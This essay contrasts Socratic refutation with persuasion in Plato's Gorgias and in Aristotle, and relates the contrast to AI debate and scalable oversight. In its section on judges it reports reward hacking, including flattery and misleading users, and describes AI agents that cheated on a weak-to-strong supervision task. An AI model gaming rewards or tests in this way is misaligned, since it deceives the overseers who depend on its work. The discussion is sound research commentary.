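# Arguing for truth and arguing for agreement: refutation, persuasion and AI debate before a fallible judge

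## Two aims an argument can have

An argument gives reasons for or against a claim. A speaker may want to show an opponent that something is true, or may want an audience to agree, and these two aims are easy to confuse. Plato and Aristotle wrote about the difference in Greece in the fourth century BC. Scholars in India, the Islamic world and medieval Europe drew up rules of disputation, partly to stop clever people from winning by any means that worked.

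The difference now has practical consequences in artificial intelligence (AI). In *AI debate*, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge's verdict can serve as the reward in training. A system trained this way may learn to be right, but because judges make mistakes, it may instead learn to be convincing even when it is wrong.

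### Many witnesses or one

Plato drew the contrast in the *Gorgias* (Lamb's translation, 1925), a dialogue about rhetoric. Socrates has said that nobody who does wrong is happy. Polus, a follower of the orator Gorgias, thinks a child could refute that, and offers Archelaus, the ruler of Macedonia, as a counterexample. Polus says Archelaus was a slave woman's son with no claim to the throne. He got his uncle and cousin drunk, took them away by night in a carriage and murdered them. Then he drowned his seven-year-old brother in a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Polus adds sarcastically that some Athenians would no doubt rather be any other Macedonian than Archelaus.

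Socrates replies that he does not admit a single point. He says Polus is refuting him the way people do in law courts, where one party brings a crowd of reputable witnesses and the other has one or none. In Plato's text Socrates calls this "quite worthless for getting at the truth", because enough respected false witnesses can defeat a man. He concedes that nearly everyone, including the whole house of Pericles, would testify for Polus, but says he himself would still not agree. The only witness he wants is Polus. By his standard, neither of them has achieved anything until the other testifies for him.

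Polus also describes the torture of a failed usurper in some detail, and Socrates answers that Polus is making his flesh creep instead of refuting him. When Polus laughs, Socrates asks whether this is another form of refutation. Polus tells him to ask anyone in the company. Socrates replies that people laughed at him when he sat on the Council because he did not know how to put a question to the vote, and that he knows how to take only one man's vote. Later, once Polus has granted that doing wrong is fouler than suffering it and accepted what follows from that, Socrates takes Polus's vote and disregards the rest. *Plato and Athenian Justice* (2013) identifies two more jabs at the courts: in the *Theaetetus* Socrates asks whether a clock should fix the limits of truth (Athenian courts timed their speakers), and a line in the *Cratylus* raises the question of whether to count names like votes.

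Mário Jorge de Carvalho, in a chapter of Carvalho and Fidalgo's *Plato's Gorgias* (2016), argues that "witness" means something different for Polus and for Socrates. Polus uses testimony to refute. For Socrates, the opponent's testimony is the result that shows some other means of refutation has worked, though Carvalho acknowledges that Socrates says almost nothing at this point about what the other means is. Carvalho also thinks the comparison with courts is a little unfair to them, because a court hears particular witnesses and can question them, whereas Polus in effect summons the whole human race. That seems right. Polus's witnesses are a problem partly because there are so many of them, but also because Socrates cannot question any of them.

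Four questions bring out what separates the two men, and one can ask them of any argument.

- Where do the premises come from? Polus draws on what everybody supposedly thinks about successful tyrants, Socrates on the answers Polus gives him.
- Whose assent counts? Polus would settle for the company's. Socrates wants that of the man who disagrees.
- Who may object? Nobody can cross-examine public opinion. Polus, when he answers, can refuse any step. An opponent in his position, who holds the contrary view, answers for himself and may reject any premise, is a *contradictor*.
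- What does success show? A show of hands tells us what the people in the room think. If a contradictor has granted premises that contradict his own claim, he cannot keep both. This still falls short of proving the claim false, because the mistake may lie in something he granted.

### The same conclusion, argued twice

Suppose a block of forty flats has an old boiler, and Ruth thinks the residents should replace it this year. Daniel, the treasurer, wants to wait until next year, because the £9,000 for a new one would earn interest in the meantime.

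At the residents' meeting, Ruth can talk to the other residents instead of Daniel. She reminds them of three days in January without hot water and mentions the £1,100 spent on repairs last winter, which she knows annoys everyone. She adds that the block next door bought a new boiler and nobody there regrets it. The vote goes 31 to 9. Daniel is one of the nine, and Ruth has not answered his reason for waiting.

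Or Ruth can question Daniel. He says he wants to wait only because it is cheaper. He agrees that £9,000 would earn £360 in a year at 4 per cent, and he supposes that repairs to the old boiler over another winter will cost about what they did last time, £1,100. Waiting would then lose the residents £740, so Daniel cannot go on calling it cheaper unless he takes back one of his answers. He takes back his repair estimate after finding from the invoices that £800 of the £1,100 paid for a new pump, which should not need replacing again. Expected repairs fall to £300, which makes waiting £60 cheaper, so Ruth loses the argument she had seemed to win.

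The £1,100 turns up in both conversations, and Daniel would have granted it in either. So it would be a mistake to think that persuaders start from what people already accept while refuters start from something firmer. Both may use premises the other side grants. At the meeting Ruth chose the figure for its effect on people who had never seen the invoices. With Daniel she chose it because his own case depended on it, and he was the person best placed to find out what was wrong with it. (Had he forgotten the pump, she would have refuted him with a misleading figure and neither of them would have known.)

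Renaud's *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias* shows that Socrates also uses persuasive methods, such as fitting his arguments to the person in front of him, proposing premises he does not accept, and working on people's shame. When Callicles, a later opponent, stops cooperating, Socrates turns to long speeches and finally to a myth. Even against Polus, he remarks in passing that most people agree with one of his premises. Renaud responds by separating the form of an argument from its purpose. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates and Gorgias had agreed that some persuasion produces knowledge and some only belief, and Renaud thinks that at times only the philosopher's intention distinguishes him from a sophist.

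If so, intention is hard to rely on, because an onlooker cannot see it. It is easier to check whether the opponent had a real chance to say no. Someone reading Ruth and Daniel's conversation can see where he was free to refuse, even without knowing her motives.

Persuading an audience also differs from jointly seeking consensus, although people describe both as seeking agreement. Polus knows his conclusion before he starts, and he wants the audience to accept it. A jury may begin with no conclusion, and any member may object to anything. In that respect deliberation is closer to Socrates than to Polus. But it stops when everybody agrees, and a group can agree on something false. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of judges deliberated over debates on scientific and technological subjects. In panels without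 much diversity, minority judges who started out right gave up their answer more often than those who started out wrong corrected theirs, even where the ones who were right had reported more confidence beforehand. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, so deliberation does not always lead towards error, but a panel's agreement alone is weak evidence that its answer is true.

### Who does the judging

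In Plato's *Republic* (348a-b), Thrasymachus has claimed that an unjust life is more advantageous than a just one, and Socrates asks Glaucon, who is not convinced by this, how they should reply. They could answer with a speech of their own, so that each side lists the advantages of its way of life. Someone would then have to count and measure the goods in each speech, and they would need judges to decide between them. Or they could proceed by question and answer, agreeing on each point as they go and acting as both judges and pleaders, which is the method Glaucon prefers.

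Doing without outside judges works only if the person answering says what he believes and can tell a good premise from a bad one. Thrasymachus soon stops meeting the first condition. He offers to nod along as one does for old women telling stories, and Socrates has to ask him not to answer against his own belief. The second condition fails in a passage near the end of the *Gorgias*, quoted by Renaud, where Socrates predicts that his own trial will be like that of a doctor prosecuted by a pastry cook before a jury of children. The children can tell which of the two gave them nicer things to eat but not which was good for their health, and the doctor can't teach them medicine by questioning them before they vote.

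### Why AI developers need judges

Developers of AI systems are increasingly in the position of that jury. To train a model, they need to give it feedback on which of its outputs were good. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, list tasks that have no key: summarising long or complex documents, open-ended research, and weighing one value against another. For these tasks, someone or something has to judge the output.

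The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. If another AI model does the rating, the method is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), human ratings are expensive and machine ratings can be brittle.

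Either way, the rater has to be able to recognise good work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a case where this could fail. Models already write a great deal of code, and if they come to write millions of lines too complicated for people to understand, it could become very difficult to tell whether they are acting as their developers intend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that safety research by AI systems may also involve arguments humans cannot evaluate, and a post of the same title concludes that human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks.

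Researchers have defined the general problem, called *scalable oversight*, in two ways. A 2016 definition, cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), describes it as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A developer could in principle meet a shortage of hours by hiring more people, but hiring does not help if nobody available can follow the work. AI debate is mainly meant to address this shortage of skill. It is still a research proposal, and *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production.

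A rater's mistakes do more harm in training than in a single decision, because training teaches the model to repeat whatever earned a high rating. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is given, instead of doing what it was meant to encourage. Kenton and colleagues mention the familiar example of flattery, along with bragging and misleading the user, all of which raters tend to score too highly.

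Anthropic caught odder cases of cheating in 2026, when it had AI agents develop methods for a weak model to teach a stronger one. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model always to pick that answer. In a coding task, where the model was supposed to predict whether a program was right, an agent ran the program against tests and used the result. Anthropic disqualified both entries, which it could do because its staff still understood what the agents had done. But in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, argues that penalizing models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

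AI debate gives the rater some help. Each *debater* is an AI system that argues one side of the question. The *judge* reads the exchange and decides which side is right, and that verdict may determine the debaters' reward. Experimenters test whether the opposition is what helps by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong. In Carro and colleagues' version of consultancy, the judge can question the consultant but has to think of the questions unaided.

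OpenAI illustrated AI debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice, an AI agent, recommends Alaska. A second agent, Bob, recommends Bali, which sounds better because it is warm. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The traveller had not thought about passports, but can probably settle how long one takes. OpenAI hoped that a person who understands less than either agent might still see which had the better argument, much as a jury does when it listens to expert witnesses.

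If the judge is like a jury, the debate resembles the court that Socrates would not accept. The important difference is that Bob can attack anything Alice says, whereas Socrates could not do this to the witnesses Polus had in mind. But Alice needs the judge's assent rather than Bob's, and OpenAI admitted from the start that people might be poor judges, either because they cannot settle even the simplest facts in dispute or because they "will believe whatever they want to believe".

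## How a refutation works and what it proves

Socrates told Polus that he could produce only one witness, Polus himself. He produces such a witness by *refutation* (in Greek, *elenchus*), an argument that derives the contradictory of an opponent's claim from premises the opponent has granted. Wolfsdorf's *Socratic Philosophizing*, a survey of the scholarship, takes a short example from Plato's *Charmides*. Charmides says that sound-mindedness is restraint. He then agrees that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing and that restraint is not always fine. If the two were the same, restraint would always be fine too, so Charmides concludes that sound-mindedness is not restraint.

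With letters for the claims, the pattern is:

1. The opponent asserts p.
2. Under questioning, the opponent grants q and r.
3. Socrates shows that q and r together entail not-p, and the opponent agrees that they do.
4. So p, q and r cannot all be true.

Scholars mostly agree up to this point, but they disagree about what comes next, because Socrates often goes on to treat p as false. The four steps leave Charmides free to decide that restraint is always a fine thing after all, just as Daniel, in the boiler example, took back his repair estimate.

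### The argument against Polus

Polus starts with three answers (*Gorgias* 474c-d). He says that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, that doing wrong is *fouler* than suffering it (the Greek word, *aischron*, also means "shameful" or "ugly"), and that being fouler does not make it worse. This is an ordinary combination of views. Polus thinks, for example, that Archelaus behaved disgracefully and benefited greatly from it.

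Socrates asks what makes us call things *fair*, the opposite of foul. He begins with bodies. We call a body fair, he suggests, either because it is useful for something or because looking at it delights the person who looks. Polus has nothing to add, and he agrees that the same goes for shapes, colours, sounds, music, laws and branches of learning. He even compliments Socrates on defining the fair by pleasure and good. The foul must then be what is painful or bad. In Plato's text the rest follows quickly:

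1. If one thing is fouler than another, it is more painful, or worse, or both.
2. Doing wrong is fouler than suffering it.
3. So doing wrong is more painful than suffering it, or worse, or both.
4. Doing wrong is not more painful, since wrongdoers do not feel more pain than their victims.
5. So doing wrong is worse than suffering it.

Polus has now contradicted his opening answer. Socrates asks whether he would choose what is worse and fouler over what is less so. Polus says he would not, and he thinks nobody else would either, "by this argument at least". Socrates takes this to show that his own claim that nobody would choose to do wrong rather than suffer it was true.

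Polus granted the second step before the argument began, and the fourth is hard to deny, because Archelaus presumably suffered less than the uncle he murdered. The argument therefore depends mostly on the definition in the first step, which Polus accepted after a few remarks about bodies and music.

### Painful to whom?

Gregory Vlastos attacked the argument at this point in "Was Polus Refuted?" (1967). Michael Pakaluk explains the objection in *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (2005), a post on his ancient philosophy blog, Dissoi Blogoi. Whatever is painful is painful to somebody, and the argument changes who that is halfway through. When Socrates defines the fair, the pleasure belongs to whoever looks or listens. The matching definition of the foul would be that it pains those who see, hear or think about it. But in the fourth step Socrates asks about the pain of the people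 who do wrong.

If Socrates had stuck to onlookers, he would have had to ask whether it is more painful to watch someone do wrong or to watch someone suffer it. Vlastos thinks that question has no clear answer, and that Polus might well have said it is more painful to watch someone do wrong. People resent a thriving villain more readily than they pity an innocent victim, and resentment hurts more. Doing wrong could then be fouler than suffering it because it is more painful to contemplate, and it would not follow that it is worse. Vlastos called the victory hollow, and a post on Dissoi Blogoi (2005) sums up his verdict as a victory over Polus the man and not over his view.

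The same question applies to "worse". Mackenzie (1982), in *A Pyrrhic Victory*, warns that Plato tends to call things good or bad without saying who benefits or suffers. Suppose murder is fouler than being murdered because of the harm it does to Macedonia. Polus can accept that without giving up anything he cares about, because he never said that Archelaus was good for Macedonia. To refute him, Socrates needs wrongdoing to be worse *for the wrongdoer*, which does not follow from the definition of the foul. This gap looks at least as serious as the one Vlastos found.

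In Dissoi Blogoi's *But the Refutation Wasn't Refuted* (2005), Pakaluk defends the argument. He says that thinking about villainy pains us because we judge it foul, so our pain cannot be the reason for the judgement. The reason must lie in doing or suffering the villainy itself, and if we count only the pain found there, the argument is valid. On Mackenzie's alternative reading, each of us comes to call things fair because they please or benefit *us*, and a general verdict builds up from many such points of view. She is answering Terence Irwin, who found such a self-centred account implausible. Irwin preferred to count pleasure to anyone, but noted that the argument then fails in much the way Vlastos said.

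Pakaluk's version may be a better argument than the one in the text, but it is not clear that Polus agreed to it. Socrates got the definition accepted by using the examples of colours and tunes, and we do seem to call those fair because they are pleasant to look at or listen to. Pakaluk endorses a reader's remark that it does not matter if Polus accepted the definition on bad grounds. Polus's grounds don't affect whether doing wrong is worse, but they matter a good deal to whether Socrates refuted him, because accepting the definition in one sense does not commit Polus to it in the sense Pakaluk's version needs.

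In a comment under Pakaluk's post, the philosopher James Doyle suggests that Socrates exposes a real problem in Polus's position even if the argument is invalid. Polus wants to agree with the cynics that everyone would love to be a tyrant, but also to keep calling injustice shameful. Doyle thinks that if Polus seriously means that injustice is shameful, he cannot also hold that tyranny is best. If he doesn't mean it, the remark is empty and just makes him feel better about himself.

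Callicles, who takes over from Polus, gives up the conventional piety and offers his own diagnosis of the argument, which Roberts reconstructs in *Callicles’ Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato’s Gorgias*. According to Callicles, Polus meant that doing wrong is more shameful *by convention*, meaning that people have agreed to disapprove of it. Socrates then argued as though Polus had meant more shameful *by nature*. If natural shamefulness alone tracks what is painful or bad, the third step no longer follows from the first two. Roberts agrees with Doyle that this reads too much into Polus, who shows no sign of having thought about nature and convention. But it is what Callicles himself thinks, so Socrates needs to answer it.

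Socrates replies to Callicles (488d-489b) that the many are stronger than any one man, since they impose their laws on him, and that Callicles himself has said the stronger are by nature better. The many also believe that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, so, Socrates argues, this must be true by nature as well. Callicles answers that by "stronger" he never meant a rabble whose only merit is physical strength. Roberts counts Socrates' argument as a failure, and Socrates does not use it again.

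### Why give up p?

Even if the argument against Polus is valid, a difficulty remains that affects every argument of this form. Vlastos named it *the problem of the elenchus* in "The Socratic Elenchus" (1983). Socrates claims to have proved a thesis false, but he has shown only that it conflicts with premises he did not argue for. Polus could keep his opening answer and reject the definition of the foul.

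Vlastos thought that Socrates had an answer, made up of two assumptions:

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- (B) Socrates's own moral beliefs are consistent.

(A) and (B) together imply (C), that all of Socrates's moral beliefs are true. If he held a false one, then by (A) he would also hold true beliefs that contradict it, and his beliefs would be inconsistent, which (B) rules out. So if he uses only premises that he accepts himself, those premises are true, and so is whatever follows from them, including that p is false. If the opponent withdraws q, (A) guarantees that the opponent has other true beliefs from which Socrates can start again. On Vlastos's account, Socrates never argues for (A) or (B). He relies on experience, because he has talked to a great many people and it has always turned out this way.

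This fits some of what Socrates says. Before the argument starts, he tells Polus that Polus already believes doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Polus denies believing this, but if (A) is true, Socrates can be confident that he does.

It does not work as a justification, though, because the experience consists of refutations, and a refutation shows only that someone's beliefs conflict. To count Polus as a man whose true beliefs contradict his false one, Socrates must already know which of Polus's beliefs are true. Richard Kraut made essentially this objection in his reply to Vlastos, which Wolfsdorf summarises. Kraut also pointed out that Socrates has a finite stock of arguments and cannot promise a new one every time an opponent withdraws a premise, and that his admissions of perplexity suggest he did not think his own beliefs consistent. In addition, (C) covers only premises that Socrates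 accepts, and he does not accept all the premises he uses. Brown's *Socratic Methods* gives the example of Euthyphro's claim that the gods quarrel with one another, which Socrates uses against him but plainly doubts.

In a reply printed in the same volume, Vlastos conceded that the *Gorgias* is the only dialogue that contains evidence for (A). He now thought that Plato had attributed (A) to Socrates to defend the method, and had soon realized that trying to support (A) from experience would be hopeless.

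Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, argues that there is nothing to solve, because Socrates aims only to show that the opponent's beliefs conflict. Benson says Socrates requires only that the opponent believe a premise and recognise that he believes it. But the opponent also believes p, so Socrates has no ground for preferring q and r to p and can conclude only that they are not all true. This result is still useful to Benson's Socrates, who wants to find out whether people have the wisdom they claim and assumes that a wise person's beliefs agree with one another. It is less useful if he also hopes to convince them. Benson counts 34 people who talk with Socrates in the dialogues, 21 of whom have some claim to wisdom that he examines. None of the 21 passes, and only seven come to accept that they are ignorant.

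Benson is right about the logic, and the case of Polus shows that the same reasoning can be used just as well against one of Socrates' premises. Socrates says that Polus already believes doing wrong is worse than suffering it, because this follows from other things he believes. But Polus also thinks that doing wrong is fouler than suffering it, though neither more painful nor worse, and it follows that a thing can be fouler without being more painful or worse. By the same standard, then, Polus already believed that the definition of the foul was false. He had practically said so when he denied that the fair and the good are the same.

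Kraut's own answer is more down to earth than Vlastos's. Every argument starts from premises for which it gives no argument, and we still think some arguments prove things, because their premises are more believable than what they overturn. Made-up numbers show how much this difference in believability matters. Suppose Charmides is 60 per cent sure of p, that sound-mindedness is restraint, and 95 per cent sure of each of the premises q and r, and treats the three as independent. He then learns that they cannot all be true. If he rules out that combination and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, his confidence in each premise falls to about 89 per cent, while his confidence in p falls to about 13 per cent. Had he begun 80 per cent sure of each of the three, his confidence in each would have fallen to 59 per cent, and he would have no more reason to give up p than q or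 r.

So a refutation can count heavily against p, but only if its premises were already more credible than p, and their credibility does not come from the refutation. Davidson warns in *Plato's Philosopher* that we all have some false beliefs without knowing which, so making our beliefs consistent may remove true ones as easily as false ones. Someone who escapes a contradiction by dropping a true premise becomes harder to refute but is worse informed than before.

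Two objections to Benson remain. The first comes from 475e, where Socrates says that doing wrong *really is* worse. Roberts, following Charles Kahn, thinks Socrates plainly takes himself to have established this, whether or not he should. The second, from Brown, is that if Socrates only exposes inconsistency, it is hard to say how he differs from Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, two brothers in Plato who refute people for sport. They practise *eristic*, argument that aims at victory, or the appearance of it, by any means. Benson answers that the brothers are content with a contradiction in words, while Socrates looks for one in what people believe.

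Brown also describes a middle position, which several scholars reached independently. A single refutation proves little, but Socrates has carried out hundreds. If everyone who denies that doing wrong is worse than suffering it ends up contradicting themselves, while people who accept it do not, he has some evidence for it, much as repeated tests give evidence in other fields. This is more modest than Vlastos's solution and more plausible. The strength of the evidence depends on the opponents. Refuting a hundred people who give in at the first difficulty provides less evidence than refuting one person who rechecks every premise for a way to keep their original claim.

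### Aristotle's conditions

Aristotle wrote the *Sophistical Refutations* to help people recognise arguments that only look like refutations, so he had to say what a real one is. Chapter 1 defines it briefly as a deduction whose conclusion contradicts the opponent's thesis. The longer definition in chapter 5, which Bolton's *The Aristotelian elenchus* translates and discusses, adds conditions:

- The conclusion must contradict the very thing the opponent asserted, and not something else that goes by the same name. It must also use the same word as the opponent, not a synonym.
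- It must follow necessarily from what the opponent granted.
- The premises must not include the point in dispute.
- The contradiction must hold in the same respect, relation, manner and time.

Aristotle illustrates the last condition with the number two, which is both double and not double without contradiction, because it is double one but not double three. Similarly, something can be painful for one person and not for another. If Vlastos is right that Socrates moved from what is painful for onlookers to what is painful for the wrongdoer, then by Aristotle's definition Polus was not refuted. Callicles's complaint about nature and convention, if it is true of Polus, would fall under the same condition.

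An argument can meet all of these conditions and still leave open which belief is false. Bolton thinks Aristotle saw this. When an argument tests whether someone knows a subject, Aristotle requires premises that the answerer believes and that anyone who knows the subject must know. If exposing a conflict were enough, Bolton points out, the second requirement would have no purpose. A man who claims to know arithmetic might say that 91 is prime but grant that 7 times 13 is 91. He could keep his claim that 91 is prime by withdrawing what he granted, but that would show that he cannot multiply, so we learn something about what he knows either way.

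Aristotle also denies that a conflict always reveals ignorance, which is a problem for Socrates as Benson reads him. A competent geometer can be misled by a badly drawn figure and still know geometry. Or someone might say, correctly, that it is better to take a walk after dinner. An opponent then gets him to accept Zeno's conclusion that motion is impossible, from which it follows that taking a walk is not better. The deduction is valid and he granted the premise, but he should take back the premise rather than give up his claim about walking.

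This works well in arithmetic, where people who know the subject agree on a good deal. It is much less clear what anyone who knows how to live must know. Polus's definition of the foul would hardly qualify, and Callicles would reject most of the other candidates.

### An opponent who must say something

Aristotle thinks the opponent has nothing to withdraw in one case. In the *Metaphysics* (IV.4, 1006a) he defends the principle of non-contradiction, that the same thing cannot both belong and not belong to the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. He says that demanding a proof of it shows a lack of education, because one cannot prove everything, and a proof of this principle would beg the question, since it would have to rely on the principle itself.

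He says one can still prove it *by refutation*, provided the person who denies it says something. The denier only has to utter a word that means something both to himself and to someone else. He does not have to assert that anything is or is not the case, since he might object that this assumes what is in dispute. Suppose he says "man" and means "two-footed animal". Then whatever is a man must be a two-footed animal, since that is what he meant by the word. "Must be" means "cannot fail to be", so it cannot be true to say that the same thing is and is not a man at the same time.

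Aristotle needs an opponent here who answers for himself. If Aristotle were arguing alone, he would have to supply the starting point, that words have definite meanings, and a critic could fairly say that he had thereby assumed the principle. When the denier supplies the starting point, he, not Aristotle, is responsible for it. The denier also cannot take it back, as Charmides could have, because if he stops meaning anything by his words, he is no longer denying the principle or anything else. Aristotle says it would be absurd to look for an argument against someone who has nothing to say, and that such a person, so far as he has nothing to say, is no better than a plant.

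It is less certain how much this proves. It seems to show that nobody can reject the principle wholesale and still talk sense. But a more careful opponent might say that a few contradictions are true, perhaps in puzzles such as "this sentence is false", while the word "man" rules things out in the ordinary way. This opponent means something definite by his words, and it is not obvious that doing so commits him to saying that *no* contradiction is ever true. One might also accept that we cannot speak or think without the principle and still wonder whether that makes it true of the world. Even so, Aristotle has gone some way towards solving Vlastos's problem for this one thesis because, unlike Socrates against Polus, he relies on a premise that his opponent has to keep in order to take part in the argument at all.

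In the next chapter Aristotle distinguishes between people who deny the principle because something puzzles them and people who deny it for the sake of argument. The puzzled are easy to cure, because one can address what is bothering them. The others need force, by which he means refuting the words they utter, since there is no sincere thought behind them to address. He had already remarked that a man who says that everything both is and is not so still walks to Megara when he thinks he should, and does not walk into a well.

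### When the answers are not sincere

Socrates usually demands that people say what they believe, and Davidson, following Vlastos, collects the passages where he does. When Protagoras offers to let a point stand "if you wish", Socrates objects that he wants to refute Protagoras and himself, not an "if you wish". He demands sincerity because he is testing the person along with the claim. He would not need it just to show that a set of sentences is inconsistent, since that does not depend on whether anyone believes them.

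Shame can keep people from saying what they think when they are being refuted. Gorgias says that an orator may use oratory unjustly, but grants that he would teach justice to any pupil who did not already know it. Socrates argues that just as someone who has learned carpentry is a carpenter, someone who has learned justice is just, so an orator trained by Gorgias could never act unjustly. Polus protests that Gorgias was merely ashamed to say he would not teach justice, and Callicles later says that Polus was caught in the same way because he too was ashamed to say what he thought. Güremen (2017), in *The Refutation of Gorgias*, finds a further problem in the comparison with carpentry. On his reading, Gorgias agrees quickly because "knowing justice" sounds like knowing *how* to act justly, whereas Socrates had been asking about knowing the truth about justice, which even an unjust person could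 know and teach.

If Gorgias really was pretending, Socrates found a conflict between what Gorgias believes and what he says in front of prospective pupils, but did not refute Gorgias's view of oratory. Shame may sometimes reveal what someone thinks instead of hiding it. Callicles later claims that the good life consists in satisfying one's desires without limit, and Socrates asks whether this includes the pleasures of *kinaidoi* (men who took the passive role in sex, whom Athenians despised). Callicles is disgusted that Socrates would bring this up. His disgust may show that he does not believe what he has been saying, or only how Athenians expected a gentleman to react.

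An answerer may also stop caring what he grants. When Thrasymachus, in the *Republic*, asks what difference it makes whether he believes his claim that injustice is a virtue, Socrates says that it makes none. Benson thinks this breaks no rule, since the claim is Socrates's target and not one of his premises. Socrates still needs him to believe the premises. But Brown notes that Thrasymachus, Protagoras and Callicles all reach a point where Socrates lets them go along with the argument without really agreeing. Brown thinks this does no harm if Socrates has already shown them to be inconsistent, but does harm if he still needs new premises from them, as he does with Callicles.

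Socrates brings two main arguments against Callicles's claim that pleasure is the good. The first is that faring well and faring badly are opposites, and nobody can do both at once in the same respect. But a thirsty man who drinks feels the pain of thirst and the pleasure of drinking together, so pleasure cannot be the same as faring well. Callicles replies that he does not understand, and Gorgias has to beg him to go on answering. The second argument is that cowards enjoy the enemy's retreat at least as much as brave men do, yet Callicles thinks that brave men are better. Callicles then says that he had been joking and had always held some pleasures to be better than others.

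By then Callicles has more or less stopped taking part. Plato has him say he is agreeing only to finish the argument and to please Gorgias. Soon he tells Socrates to find someone else or carry on alone, and for a while Socrates asks and answers the questions himself (505c-507c). Socrates invites anyone present to interrupt if he grants himself something untrue, but nobody does.

Scholars disagree about whether Callicles has lost. Jenks (2007), in *The Sounds of Silence*, cites several commentators who think that Socrates fails to refute Callicles, or defeats him without refuting his theory. They say a pure hedonist could have answered that better pleasures are simply more pleasant ones. Jenks thinks the argument from thirst had already ruled out that answer by showing that "good" and "pleasant" behave differently, and that Callicles goes quiet because speaking would mean contradicting himself.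 Roberts also sees progress, because Socrates undermines the view behind Callicles' complaint about nature and convention by attacking his beliefs about self-control and the good life.

The argument from thirst is weaker than Jenks needs. He concedes that it has to be modified because, as Aristotle observed, one can enjoy a pleasant smell without first having suffered a bad one. Callicles' silence doesn't show what Jenks wants it to either. Callicles may be quiet because he has no answer, but he may also be bored, angry, or certain that he has spotted a trick he can't name. Aristotle's denier stops denying anything when he falls silent, whereas Callicles can fall silent and keep his opinion. By the standard Socrates set for Polus, that silence counts for nothing, because Callicles has not testified.

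Callicles comes closest to testifying at 513c, where he says that Socrates somehow seems right to him but that, like most people, he is not quite convinced. Socrates attributes this to Callicles's love of the Athenian people, and thinks Callicles would be convinced if they went over the same questions more often and better. At the end of the dialogue Socrates urges him once more to live justly, and Callicles does not reply.

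## Arguing from premises the audience already accepts

An orator would not have needed Callicles to agree, provided that enough other people did. Early in the *Gorgias*, Socrates asks Gorgias whether learning something is the same as believing it. Gorgias thinks they are different, and Socrates gives a reason, which is that beliefs can be false but knowledge cannot. This leads them to distinguish persuasion that gives knowledge from persuasion that gives only belief (454e). Gorgias readily admits that courtroom oratory gives only belief. Socrates adds that it could hardly do more, because nobody could teach such a large crowd about such important matters in a short time.

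Gorgias sees nothing wrong with this. He says he has gone with his brother, a doctor, to patients who were refusing medicine or surgery, and persuaded them when his brother could not. Those patients presumably ended up with a true belief and better health. But Gorgias could also have talked them into a useless operation, since he grants in Plato's text that an orator need not know any medicine and is more convincing than a doctor only to people who know none either (459a-c).

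In Plato's *Meno* (Lamb's translation, 1924), Socrates describes a better way to use what people already accept. He defines shape as the only thing that always accompanies colour. Meno calls this silly, because someone might say he did not know what colour was. Socrates replies that his answer was true, and that he would tell an eristic questioner to refute it if he could. But between friends, he says, an answer should be "more suited to dialectic", which means it should be true and use only what the other person admits to knowing (75c-d). So he checks that Meno understands what a limit is and what geometers mean by a solid, and then defines shape as the limit of a solid.

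Meno then asks about colour, and Socrates answers in the style of Gorgias. He gets Meno to accept the theory that objects give off streams of particles, some of which fit the passages in our eyes, and defines colour as a stream that fits our sight. Meno thinks this is excellent. Socrates suspects Meno likes it because it is familiar, and says the definition of shape was better. Meno had accepted the starting points of both definitions, so we cannot judge which was better by his acceptance.

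### What everyone thinks, or most people, or the wise

Aristotle begins the *Topics* by promising a method for reasoning about any problem from *accepted premises* (in Greek, *endoxa*). These are views held by everyone, by most people, or by the wise (all of them, most of them, or the most famous). He contrasts them with the first principles of a science, which we should believe in their own right and not because of who holds them. A doctor's opinion about fevers counts as an accepted premise, as long as it doesn't contradict what most people think.

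Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations* sorts arguments between two people into four classes, mainly by their premises:

- *Didactic* arguments start from the principles of the subject and not from the learner's opinions. The learner has to take the principles on trust.
- *Dialectical* arguments start from accepted premises and end with the contradictory of somebody's thesis.
- *Examinational* arguments test whether the answerer knows a subject, like the multiplication that exposed the man who thought 91 was prime.
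- *Contentious* arguments start from premises that seem to be accepted but are not, or only seem to reach their conclusion.

ICAR's *Dialectic*, a reference entry from a French research laboratory, gives a simple example of a dialectical argument. Peter says that power is good. Everyone agrees that power corrupts and that corruption is bad. If good things exclude what is bad, power cannot be good. Peter may feel that he never believed power *always* corrupts, but in Aristotle's standard version of the exercise, as *The Aristotelian elenchus* points out, the answerer normally has to grant what is generally accepted, whether or not he believes it. The argument may therefore fail to show that Peter contradicts himself, and since Aristotle says that accepted premises are sometimes false, it may also fail to show that Peter is wrong.

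### Are accepted premises for testing or for persuading?

Scholars disagree about what arguments from accepted premises are good for. Spranzi argues in *The Nature And Purpose Of Dialectic* (2010) that they test claims to knowledge. Spranzi thinks a premise qualifies because of the authority of the people who hold it, whether or not it is true. If a competent answerer who wants to resist the conclusion still grants every premise, then presumably no other critic could have objected either. The result, unlike successful persuasion, therefore doesn't depend on one person's state of mind.

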